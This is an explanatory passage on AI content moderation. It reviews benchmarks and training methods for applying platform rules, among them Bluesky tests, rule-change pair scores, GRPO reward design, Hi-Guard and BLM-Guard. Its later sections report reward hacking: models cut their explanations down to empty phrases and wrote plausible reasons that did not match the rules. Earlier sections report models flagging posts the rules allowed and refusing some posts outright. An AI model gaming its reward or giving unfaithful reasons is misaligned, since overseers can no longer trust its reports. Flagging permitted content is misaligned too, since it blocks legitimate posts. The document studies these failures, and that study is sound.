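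Gemma and Qwen, open-weight models that a platform can run on its own computers, came close to Gemini. On near-moderated posts, Gemini found 87% of the violations with a precision of 0.80. Bluesky's system scores zero on these posts because the researchers picked only posts that it had left unlabelled.

### What the best score means in posts

If 27 of 1,000 random posts break the rules, Gemini finds about 18 of them, misses 9 and wrongly flags 15 permitted posts, which gives an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky had 1.41 billion posts in 2025, according to its *2025 Transparency Report*. At the same rates, Gemini would have missed about 13 million violations and wrongly flagged about 21 million posts.

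Those totals are rough because the test included only 27 violations. Finding 18 of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 48% to 81% (95% confidence interval, Wilson's method). The range for precision is about 38% to 70%. The test can't rank the models by recall, since Gemini and GPT-5.6 differ by only two or three posts.

The labels add further uncertainty. Among the randomly sampled posts, the two labellers initially disagreed about more posts than they finally judged to be violations. If they were wrong about 3 of Gemini's 15 false alarms, its precision would rise from 55% to 64%.

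The paper also gives inconsistent totals. An appendix puts the violating share of random posts at 2.4% instead of 2.7%, and the published recall figures fit 24 violations better than 27. On that count, Gemini found 16, missed 8 and wrongly flagged 13. The likely reason for the inconsistency is that the researchers did not give the models the video posts, which the collection includes according to the dataset's description, *ModerationBench*. That may also explain why Bluesky flagged 0.6% of the random posts in one table and 0.3% in another. Bluesky's recall of 0.12 with no false alarms means 3 correct flags among 24 violations, which matches the lower figure. If the other three flags were correct and fell on videos, Bluesky's recall on the full thousand would be 6 of 27, or 22%.

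Even so, the models clearly found more violations than Bluesky did. It is less clear that they are better classifiers, because Bluesky chose to apply automatic labels only at very high scores. Its software applies a self-harm label only if Hive's score is at least 0.96, and a pornography label based on sexual activity only if the score is at least 0.90. People assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The gap between 0.60 and 0.22 therefore partly reflects what Bluesky chose to tolerate.

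Speed and cost are smaller obstacles than they were in 2024, when Willner and Chakrabarti considered general language models too slow and expensive for live moderation. With the full rules in the prompt, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute on one Nvidia H200 chip. At that speed, about 55 chips running all year could process a year of Bluesky posts, though busy hours would require more. Gemini cost about one cent per post.

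### Past decisions in place of rules

Majumdar and colleagues compared this with a method closer to case law. The prompt kept the short label definitions but replaced the reasons and detailed rules with posts that Bluesky had already labelled, ten for each label, plus ten safe posts. The researchers chose the ten at random, by how typical they were of the label, or by how similar they were to the post under review.

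Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, about the same as with rules. Gemma's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell to 0.31. Most of the other open models did worse with examples than with rules.

The most similar examples caused the most false positives, with an average rate across ten models of 29%, compared with 14% for typical examples. The "rude" label was the biggest source of these false alarms. Voting among similar memes had helped Mei and colleagues' classifier, but that vote included both harmful and harmless memes. In the Bluesky test, the model would see a mildly grumpy post alongside the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, while the safe examples all came from organisations' accounts, where grumpy posts are rare. The prompt therefore probably lacked examples of posts that were almost rude but allowed.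 The researchers also disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels, so some of the examples were mislabelled.

Examples also make the prompt much longer, particularly when they include images. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with typical examples than with the full rules. Gemini cost 2.7 times as much, and GPT-5.6 cost about 32 times as much ($2,001 instead of $63 for the whole benchmark). For posts like these, written rules are the better choice. Adding a few well-chosen examples to the full rules might still help, but the study did not test that combination.

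### One set of rules, two readings

After the models had labelled the moderated posts, the researchers asked them to explain each decision and quote the rules that supported it. Gemma never quoted 50% of the 177 rules, Qwen 48% and Gemini 47%. The moderated posts covered nine types of harm, so rules on copyright, fraud or fake accounts were unlikely to apply, and the omissions don't prove that the models ignored half the document. Because the models quoted rules only after choosing a label, the quotations can't show which rules influenced that choice.

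The rules the models quoted are more informative where the models disagreed. When Gemma and Qwen chose the same label, they quoted similar rules (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the rules rank in the same order by how often each model quoted them). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, two rules in the prompt fit the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence against groups, while Qwen called it safe and quoted the rule that permits provocative political opinion.

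Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen had disagreed and judged whether one model's decision was better, both were acceptable, or neither was. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the original labels. The lower figure shows that the full text of the rules can still support more than one verdict, even when careful people read it. It doesn't show that the original labelling was careless, because it comes from a different task and covers only hard posts.

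### Why safety models did worse

Some developers train models to detect harmful content, usually in the prompts and answers of chatbots. In this test, these models moderated social media posts worse than general models did. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety model, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when it applied its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's rules in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44 with the same rules. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the safe posts under its own categories and 4% under Bluesky's.

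Its training had apparently fixed its definition of harm. Even when the prompt defined nudity and rudeness, it often allowed insults aimed at particular people and images it treated as not explicit enough. Shieldstral, a newer safety model designed to accept different rules, had the opposite problem of flagging too much. It found 96% of the violations but flagged a third of random posts, for an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model. Both safety models are smaller than the general models in these comparisons, so size may explain part of the difference.

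### Rules that depend on context

Majumdar and colleagues judged each post without the conversation around it or the pages it linked to. A reply such as "you would know" may be an insult or a compliment depending on what came before. The study also left out video and audio, and none of the labellers was a professional moderator.

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the conversation around a comment helps a model judge it. They used Reddit, where each community writes its own rules and moderators often reply in public to say which rule a comment has broken. They paired each of 13,371 such comments with another from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. For each comment, the model received the community's description and all its rules, and had to choose either the broken rule or "No rules broken". Always choosing "No rules broken" would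 be right half the time.

GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time. It chose the correct rule for 43% of the violating comments and recognised 73% of the permitted ones. Giving the model the discussion, the original post, its images and who wrote each comment raised accuracy by less than three percentage points over the comment alone, and the images did not improve accuracy.

The task is harder than deciding whether to flag a comment, because the model must also identify which rule the comment breaks. In a forum about Santa Monica, for example, a user told an opponent "You must work for Dell" and insulted Dell himself. The moderators applied a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respect. This counts as an error even though the model recognised a violation. Some reference labels are also doubtful, because moderators may have missed some comments they didn't answer,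 and because the researchers matched decisions from 2023 or earlier to the rules in force in November 2025.

GPT-5.2 did better on civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%), which most communities regulate in similar ways, than on relevance (44%) and low-effort comments (43%). What counts as low effort depends on habits that members learn by taking part. The written rule may describe little of these habits, and showing the model the thread doesn't supply the rest.

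Rules also depend on one another. A model that recognises a sale and a shelter in the same post still has to work out that the exception lifts the ban. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests this with 93 rules, 92 relations between them and 2,166 expert-reviewed combinations of image and text. Models could often pick out the relevant evidence but frequently failed to combine it into a justified decision. In part of the test, models must also judge whether they have enough information to decide, which was missing in the case of the puppy advertisement. Neither spelling out the rules nor prompting the models to reason consistently fixed their errors on this part.

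### What a prompt can promise

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that written rules in a prompt give no guarantee about how a model will behave. One reason is that the company that built the model gives it instructions that take priority over the platform's, so a rule that looks firm to a moderator can be overridden. In a related example from the Bluesky test, Google's Gemini refused to process up to 0.7% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained rules. When the prompt contained examples, some of them explicit, Google's filter blocked 11.4%. Such failures matter because explicit material is where the platform most needs an answer.

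Neumann and colleagues offer an argument but no new experiment. Their argument is strongest against the idea that writing a rule is the same as enforcing it. It doesn't rule out a bound on average error, which a platform can still estimate from a random sample of labelled posts. But the bound would apply only to one combination of prompt and model, so if the provider replaces the model, the platform has to measure again, even if its rules have not changed.

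Neumann and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even if the model made no errors. On Reddit and similar sites, volunteers argue over difficult posts, and the rules change as a result. If a model takes over those decisions, the volunteers lose practice in applying their own rules and may start rewording them to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because users need someone who can answer for a removal and reverse it.

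## Rules that change or conflict with what the model has learned

A general model has already learned a good deal about what people usually consider harmful before a platform gives it any rules. When a rule agrees with that learning, a correct verdict could come from either. Which one the model relies on matters when a platform changes its rules or allows something that most others forbid. For example, if a forum for smallholders decides to permit the sale of live animals, its model has to stop flagging those posts, even if they look suspicious.

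To test whether a model follows a changed rule, researchers keep the post fixed, change the rule so that the correct label changes, and check whether the verdict changes too. Ordinary traffic is a poor test because most posts are harmless under any version of the rules. Their verdicts should stay the same, so a model could ignore a rule change and lose hardly any accuracy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models more and more of Bluesky's rules, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts on random posts and 96% of Qwen3.5's never changed.

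A stricter measure uses pairs. Each pair consists of one post and two rules that require opposite labels, and the model scores only if both verdicts are right. A model whose verdict never depends on the rule gets exactly one of the two right every time, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero. In general, if a share $a$ of the verdicts on such pairs is correct, the pair score $p$ must satisfy

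$$\max(0,\,2a-1)\;\le\; p\;\le\; a$$

An accuracy of 70% is therefore compatible with any pair score from 40% to 70%.

### Training on contradictory labels

CoPE is a nine-billion-parameter text model that takes a set of written rules and a text, then outputs 1 or 0. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it using what they call contradictory-example training. Each training item combines a rule, a text and a label, and the same text appears with opposite labels under different rules.

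Take the post "Selling my hamster, £10, cage included" and three possible rules.

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| A. Users may not sell live animals. | Violating |
| B. Users may not sell dogs or cats. | Permitted |
| C. Users may sell live animals but may not state a price. | Violating |

If training includes all three items, a model that ignores the rule must give the post the same score each time. Its lowest possible average cross-entropy loss is 0.64, at a score of 2/3. A model that uses the rule can give scores close to 1, 0 and 1, which brings its loss close to zero. Training therefore rewards using the rule, which it would not do if every item came with rule A.

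Rule C also prevents a model from ranking posts once by how harmful they seem and then moving its cut-off up or down to suit each rule. That would work if the rules differed only in strictness. But rule B forbids a second post, "Puppy for sale, message me", and allows the hamster post, while rule C does the opposite, so no single ranking of the two posts fits both rules.

CoPE's training data contained both kinds of variation. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate "seed" set of rules for each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and then four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict. They had an AI model reword the variants so that CoPE could not rely on familiar phrases. For some of the areas they also made three to five small edits to each of the five versions, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech rule protects. This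 produced 15 to 25 versions of those seed rules. (An AI system proposed most of the labels, and people reviewed the doubtful ones.)

The researchers tested CoPE on texts and rule versions they had kept out of training. The table compares its F1 score with that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024.

| Area | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset (ETHOS) | 84% | 84% |
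| Incivility | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the low score for harassment came from inconsistent labels or from the difficulty of the subject. Harassment often depends on who is writing to whom and how often, which a single text may not show.

The results show that a small model can apply many versions of a rule about as well as GPT-4o did. They are weaker evidence that the model follows changes to the rule, because an F1 score can stay high if most texts have the same label under neighbouring versions, and the paper reports no pair scores. The ETHOS result adds little on this point, because a model could do well on that dataset without adapting to a rule change. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two safety models with fixed categories of harm, scored 83% and 82% on it.

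The method also needs rules that people apply almost identically. Chakrabarti and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers, and they left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many real rules would not meet these conditions. CoPE also covers only English text, not images.

### One image, five sets of rules

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR, extends the question to images. It introduces a test, SafeEditBench, and a model trained to adapt to new rules, SafeGuard-VL. To build the test, the researchers used an image editor to remove only the offending detail from unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators then labelled the roughly 60 pairs of images under five sets of rules.

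Gemini generated the rules, and some are deliberately odd. According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, the most permissive set allows shocking or hateful images unless they also involve something like a threat against a particular person, and none of the test images violate it. The strictest set forbids even pictures of a kiss, and 59% of the test images violate it.

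SafeGuard-VL did not adapt well to changes in the rules. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an overall score of 48.7. The version of SafeGuard-VL trained with rewards for correct verdicts scored 45.6, and adding edited images to its training raised that to 49.4, less than a point above the base model. This best version flagged 46% of the images under the permissive rules, although none of them broke those rules. Under the strictest rules, its F1 was 66, lower than the score of about 74 that a system would get by flagging every image.

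The training did improve SafeGuard-VL's results on UnsafeBench, a test with one conventional set of rules. The reward-trained version scored 62.4, compared with 41.7 for the base model. The model became better at finding images most people would call harmful, but not at changing its verdict when the definition of harm changed.

Piao and colleagues also showed that a model trained on a single set of rules can fail badly under others. They fine-tuned a model on labels from the permissive set, under which every image is acceptable. The model learned to call everything safe, so it scored 100% under those rules and zero under the other four.

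### Scoring the change itself

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test that reports pair scores. It has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 rules, and almost every image is acceptable in some cases and forbidden in others. For example, a rule for medical education might allow nudity in a medical picture, while a rule for a family site forbids it. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a program applied the rules to those facts to produce the labels. Human judgments on a sample of the cases matched the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

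| Model | Accuracy | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 5% |
| SafeGuard-VL (reward-trained version) | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72% |

The first three models' verdicts almost never depended on the rule. Llama Guard had also kept to its own definitions of harm when judging Bluesky posts. SafeGuard-VL again followed rule changes no better than its base model. The large general models responded to the rules, but even Gemini got both verdicts right for only about half the pairs.

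PolicyShiftGuard, the model that Song and colleagues trained, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Part of its training used matched prompts with the same image, where one prompt's rules forbid the image and the other's allow it. Write $s^{+}$ for the model's "unsafe" score under the forbidding rules and $s^{-}$ for its score under the permitting ones. An extra term in the loss compares the two:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\left(0,\; m-(s^{+}-s^{-})\right)$$

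This term is zero only when the first score exceeds the second by at least the margin $m$. Since the image is the same in both prompts, the model can create that gap only by responding to the rules. Without this term, the average F1 fell from 77 to 59, even though the model trained on the same additional prompts. At least in this set-up, the model needed a direct comparison between the extra examples as well as the examples themselves.

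PolicyShiftGuard did worse on unfamiliar rules. Its F1 was 87 on the kinds of rules it had trained on and 67 on rules that Song and colleagues had held back from training. Its pair score fell only slightly, from 74% to 70%. On the held-back rules, Gemini 3 Flash had higher accuracy than PolicyShiftGuard (78% compared with 70%) but a lower pair score (56%). Accuracy and the pair score can differ because the pair score counts only cases in which the same image and the same type of risk appear with both labels.

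A high pair score is good evidence that a model responds to the kinds of change in the test. It offers much less assurance about the next rule a platform writes. The average bound on error extends to this case if the verdict $f$ and the reference label $y$ depend on the rules $R$ as well as the post $x$:

$$P_{(x,R)\sim D}\,[\,f(x,R)\neq y(x,R)\,]\le\varepsilon$$

where $D$ now describes a mixture of rules as well as posts. The bound covers new rules only if they resemble those in the mixture, and even then only on average, so a model could satisfy it and misapply one particular rule every time. Song and colleagues' held-back rules belonged to the same seven types of risk as the training rules and had the same structure, and accuracy still dropped. A platform's next rule could differ much more, for example by covering a harm that nobody had named before or by depending on a user's past behaviour.

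### Similar rules that need different evidence

Rule changes may be hardest when the old and new rules both concern harm but require different evidence. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge the same texts under three separate rules. The first forbids texts dominated by explicit or severe language, the second forbids texts whose author supports or encourages harm, and the third forbids practical instructions for causing harm. "Someone should slash that landlord's tyres" breaks the rule on encouragement but gives no instructions. A warning to car owners that explains exactly how thieves disable an alarm could break the rule on instructions without encouraging theft.

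Two of the datasets, Civil Comments and X-Sensitive, contain users' comments and posts. X-Sensitive covers subjects such as drugs and self-harm. When the encouragement and instruction rules required different labels, the models gave the correct label under both rules in only 22% to 39% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 29% of cases on Civil Comments and 39% on X-Sensitive.

The same low pair score can have opposite causes. On Civil Comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 25% of the texts that broke the encouragement rule, so it probably failed most pairs by allowing the text under both rules. Llama 3.1 caught 62% of them but still got only 28% of the pairs right, which suggests that it often flagged hostile comments for instructions they didn't contain. These faults need different fixes, so a platform needs to look at the separate verdicts as well as the pair score.

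Models distinguished the rule on explicit language from the other two more often, getting 42% to 84% of such pairs right. But they applied it too strictly, flagging mild or passing uses of strong words that the rule allowed. As a result, they often gave two different verdicts on text that both rules permitted.

Some of the errors may be in the reference labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how strongly the author supports what the text describes, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. When five people judged 200 of the texts, the majority agreed with the encouragement label 84% of the time and the instructions label 98% of the time. If errors in the two labels were independent, a perfect model would still match both labels in about 82% of pairs. Faulty labels therefore cannot explain most of the gap, but they make differences of a few points between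 models hard to interpret.

### When the rules allow offensive posts

A rule that permits what safety training discourages creates the most direct conflict. *GMP* (Generalized Moderation Policy; Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested this conflict with 2,000 English texts and rules for four imaginary online services. The rules allowed anything they didn't explicitly forbid. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's F1 scores.

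| Service | What its rules forbid | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Live news comments | Hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; class discrimination; immoral behaviour | 0.63 |
| Live esports chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; disability discrimination | 0.56 |
| Shopping reviews | All insults; immoral behaviour; hate over nationality or sexual orientation | 0.77 |
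| Coding forum | All hate; prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance | 0.48 |

One text mocked a millennial as unable to deal with people except through a phone. The esports rules don't prohibit age prejudice, so the text was allowed. DeepSeek-R1 flagged it anyway, with age prejudice as the stated reason, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly let it through.

Dong and colleagues attribute the weak results for esports to this kind of conflict. They say the chat is full of permitted insults, which safety training pushes models to flag. GPT-4.1, their example, had a precision of 0.72 on shopping reviews and 0.51 on esports chat. The drop could also come from a difference in how many texts break each service's rules, because the shopping rules forbid all insults, the most common offence in the collection. If half the texts broke the shopping rules and 29% broke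 the esports rules, that difference alone would produce the whole drop. The texts that models flagged despite an explicit permission are better evidence of a conflict than the scores for each service.

The labels also give an advantage to three of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GPT-4o, because those models wrote the reference labels together. People decided a label only when all three disagreed.

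Some models left the conflict unresolved by not answering. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 94% of the texts under three of the four sets of rules, so Dong and colleagues left it out of the ranking. The larger gpt-oss-120b failed to give one on 13% to 46% of the texts, depending on the rules. A platform that treated a missing answer as "permitted" would let these posts through, and one that sent them all to human reviewers would save little work.

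Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 across six models from 0.58 to 0.61, and the coding forum improved most. One example showed an insult that the rules explicitly allowed, so the gain may come partly from clarifying that models should not flag what the rules permit.

Letting a model reason before it answers has had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 on the changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. In Song and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the pair score of the largest Qwen3.5 model from 19% to 30% but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard did worse when its training included written reasoning.

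*LPG* (2026) isolated the effect of a single rule by deleting only the rule that a text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom rules, did so in only 36%. The test used a dataset for safety filters, so these rates may not hold for platform posts, but any platform could run the same check on its own rules.

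### Posts that break several rules

A rule change is harder to apply when a post contains more than one violation. Suppose a comment insults a politician and also attacks people of the politician's nationality. If the platform forbids both, a model that notices only the insult still reaches the right verdict. If the platform then allows insults, the right verdict depends entirely on the attack, which the model missed.

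Dong and colleagues tested this separately with 1,400 texts and 12 types of violation. Of the 980 texts that broke a rule, 81% broke at least two. They made some of these texts by having an AI model merge shorter ones, so texts with multiple violations are probably more common in this test than on a real platform.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when the researchers pooled all its decisions, but 0.54 when they calculated F1 for each of the 12 types of violation and averaged the results. The pooled score depends mostly on common types such as insults, with 575 examples, while the average gives the same weight to drug abuse, with 34, so the gap means the model handled rare violations much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 found on average 81% of the violations in each offending text. A platform that only needs to know whether to remove a post may not notice the violations the model missed until it relaxes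 the rule the model did apply. The model could then wrongly allow posts that still break other rules.

### Changing the cases instead

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system called CaseLaw, which uses a library of past cases and their labels to guide decisions on new posts. When the rules change, the platform updates the library and leaves the model and its prompt unchanged. For the smallholders' forum, someone would relabel the old animal sales as permitted.

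This avoids the problem of wording a rule for a model, but the library's labels then have to be kept consistent. If a moderator relabels the puppies and misses the parrots, the library contains two contradictory rules, and nothing in the text of either would reveal it. The test posts also need relabelling when the rules change. *Case as Judge* compares each verdict with the label that applies at the time of the decision, because using older labels would count verdicts that are correct under the new rules as mistakes.

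## Training by reward, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. If the answers should contain reasoning as well as a label, someone has to write that reasoning for thousands of posts. Reinforcement learning avoids this work because the model writes its own answers. A program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The platform needs only a label for each training post and a formula for the score, but a score based on the label does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

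### Scoring a group of answers

Several recent moderation systems use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training and has nothing to do with a platform's rules.) For each training post, the model writes several answers, and the program gives each answer $i$ a reward $R_i$. It then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

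$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Li and colleagues used this method to train Hi-Guard, the vision-language stage of Xiaohongshu's moderation system. Its main model sorts each risky post into a category with four levels, from a broad domain down to a specific behaviour. For a photograph of someone hurting a cat, the correct path is violence and abuse, animal harm, abuse acts, cat abuse. The model earns 1 point for each correct level. If it picks a sibling (another category under the same parent), it loses $2^{l-1}$ points at level $l$, so the penalty rises from 1 at the top level to 8 at the bottom. An unrelated category scores 0. The total reward is the average of the four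 level scores, plus 1 point if the answer follows the required format of reasoning first, then the category.

Suppose the model writes four answers about the cat:

| Answer | Points by level | Average | Reward with format point | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.54 |
| Sibling at level 2 | 1, −2, 0, 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Sibling at level 3 | 1, 1, −4, 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
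| Sibling at level 4 | 1, 1, 1, −8 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −1.23 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.81. Training therefore pushes the model towards the first answer, neither towards nor away from the second, and away from the other two.

The last answer gets three levels right but still receives the lowest reward. Li and colleagues designed the penalties this way because moderators and models most often confuse neighbouring categories. A model that calls the post safe also gets −0.25, the same reward as one that recognises the cruelty but names the wrong animal.

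The formula can also reward an answer the model could tell was wrong more than a guess that might be right. Suppose the model is sure of the first three levels and considers three behaviours equally likely at the fourth. A guess earns 0.50 on average, while an answer with the wrong topic at level 2 earns 0.75. Even an answer that the program cannot read gets 0.00, more than the −0.25 for a near miss. Li and colleagues do not break down the errors by level, so their results don't show whether the model exploited this.

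### What Hi-Guard gained from the rules

Hi-Guard first runs a two-billion-parameter filter that labels each post safe or risky. Its seven-billion-parameter main model then receives only the risky posts, along with the written rules for the candidate categories. Li and colleagues tested versions with and without these parts on 10,000 posts from categories in the training data and 7,000 from categories outside it.

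| Version | Accuracy, known categories | Accuracy, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone, no rules | 72.8% | 62.7% |
| Main model alone, with rules | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| Filter and main model, no rules | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| Filter and main model, with rules | 84.3% | 81.6% |
| Full Hi-Guard, with four-level categories and penalties | 86.5% | 84.1% |
| Calling every post safe | 80.0% | 80.0% |

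Safe posts made up 80% of each test set, so a system that labelled every post safe would be more accurate than several of these versions. Hi-Guard's average recall was 80% on known categories and 59% on new ones.

Adding the rules raised accuracy on new categories by 11 points without the filter and by 2.4 points with it. Recall on those categories hardly changed in either case, so most of the gain must have come from safe posts that the model stopped flagging. Detailed rules had the same effect in the Bluesky test. The filter already removes many safe posts, which would explain why the rules improved accuracy less when it was used.

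Reward training alone was not enough. On new categories, the reward-trained version without rules or filter was less accurate than the 72.0% Li and colleagues got with ordinary fine-tuning on labels.

Li and colleagues then ran Hi-Guard on 10% of Xiaohongshu's live content for ten days. Its accuracy was 85.06%, its precision 51.09% and its recall 79.14%. The precision is averaged over risk categories, so it is not the share of all flags that were right. About 20% of the posts that reach this stage usually break a rule, so calling every post safe would again have given an accuracy of roughly 80%.

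The share of content that went to human moderators fell by 56%, to 0.24%, which implies it was about 0.55% before. This is a large cut in human review, but it also gave people fewer chances to notice mistakes. The paper also does not explain who supplied the reference labels for the live posts.

### When only the label earns a reward

Software can check some kinds of reasoning step by step. Compilers find errors in code, and other programs can verify many steps in mathematics. Meta's AI researchers point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that moderation has no such checker. The simplest reward therefore depends only on the final label.

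A model can earn the full reward with or without careful reasoning. For the puppy advertisement, it might note the price, look for any sign of a registered shelter and conclude that the post breaks the rules, or it might write a sentence with no useful content and give the same verdict. Training favours the first kind of answer only if careful reasoning makes the correct verdict more likely.

The Meta team trained models this way on moderation tasks from the company's products. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many ended up as an almost meaningless phrase followed by "True" or "False". The team calls this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage.

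The remaining explanations were also unreliable. When the team applied rewards to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the model increasingly ignored the instructions and went off topic. A model first trained on worked answers kept an orderly format, but it wrote plausible reasons to fit the rewarded label, even when they did not match the rules in the prompt.

A simple count of errors would have hidden the problem. If one in ten of a model's statements is false, an explanation with ten statements contains one error on average, while an explanation with two contains 0.2. The count falls by 80% although the error rate is the same. The Meta team found that measured factual errors decreased in this way as explanations got shorter, with no real improvement in how well the model kept to the evidence.

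*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, a study from Qatar on hateful and propagandistic memes, also found that the reasoning got shorter as the reward went up. The researchers added a small reward for reasoning that reached a minimum length, with nothing extra beyond that length, so that the model would not gain by padding its answers. This steadied the length of the reasoning and raised F1, averaged over the classes, from 0.79 to 0.80 on Hateful Memes and from 0.58 to 0.60 on a set of Arabic memes. A minimum length prevents empty answers, but a long explanation may still not give the model's real reasons.

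### Rewarding the reasoning too

The Meta team's remedy was a reward with four equally weighted parts:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The first part rewards the correct label, the second the required layout, and the third a length within a target range. The fourth scores the reasoning against a rubric, or list of criteria, using another language model or a set of human annotations. In a profile-matching task, for example, this means checking whether the reasoning compared the two profile pictures correctly.

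On one task, a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.61 when trained with the full reward, compared with 0.49 when trained with a reward for label and format alone. The length part of the reward did not help this model until the team added the rubric. Both scores are quite uncertain, with a range of 0.51 to 0.71 for the full reward and 0.41 to 0.58 for the simpler one. But a second model improved by a similar amount, from 0.47 to 0.60, so chance is a less likely explanation.

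The higher F1 means that the model chose the correct label more often. It doesn't show whether the model's written reasons became a more accurate account of how it chose. The rubric reward doesn't show this either, because a model can earn it by working through the rules or by learning to write reasoning that looks sound to the judge.

This problem is worse when the judge knows the answer. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check short video advertisements on the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Such advertisements can mislead when their parts don't match, for instance when the pictures are truthful but the voice-over exaggerates. A large model first wrote worked examples that described selected frames, compared them with the speech and reasoned towards a verdict. A smaller model learned from these examples and was then trained with GRPO.

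The BLM-Guard reward has three parts. The first gives the model half a point for identifying the correct kind of risk and another half for the specific violation. The second gives a point for the right format. The third is a grade for the model's reasoning, given by a second model, the critic. The critic also receives the platform's guidelines and the correct labels, and it writes its own grading principles for each case. Because it has the correct labels, it can easily give high marks to any argument that reaches them.

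The critic made a large difference to the results:

| Training | Both labels exactly right | F1 for risky advertisements | Consistency of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 78.3% | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| With rewards for labels and format | 80.1% | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| With the critic as well | 91.4% | 0.969 | 0.845 |

GPT-4o, another language model, scored the reasoning's consistency by how well it matched moderation principles. The critic had trained the model to do well on a very similar test, so we would expect a higher score.

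BLM-Guard's published results leave serious doubt about how often it flags harmless advertisements. The main table lists the share of harmless advertisements it classified correctly as 98.6% in one column and 78.1% in another. The second figure is lower than that of several untrained models, despite the caption's claim that BLM-Guard had the best results on every measure. The table also gives two values for recall on risky advertisements, 0.950 and 0.962. Suppose 1% of advertisements broke the rules and recall was 0.962. About 41% of flags would then be correct if the 98.6% figure is right, but only about 4% if the 78.1% figure is.

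### Scores that cluster near 0 and 1

Reasoning before the verdict also changes what a model's score means. The score is the probability the model gives to a label, and by the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion. The score is then close to 0 or 1, even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to the opposite verdict. Two posts with scores of 0.99 may differ greatly in how doubtful they are, so a platform that wants to send doubtful posts to human reviewers cannot find them by setting a threshold on the score.

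The Meta team tried to recover the doubt by having the model reason about the same post several times. If $r$ is one piece of reasoning and $q$ is the prompt, the score becomes an average over the reasoning that the model might produce:

$$P(y=1 \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[P(y=1 \mid r, q)\right]$$

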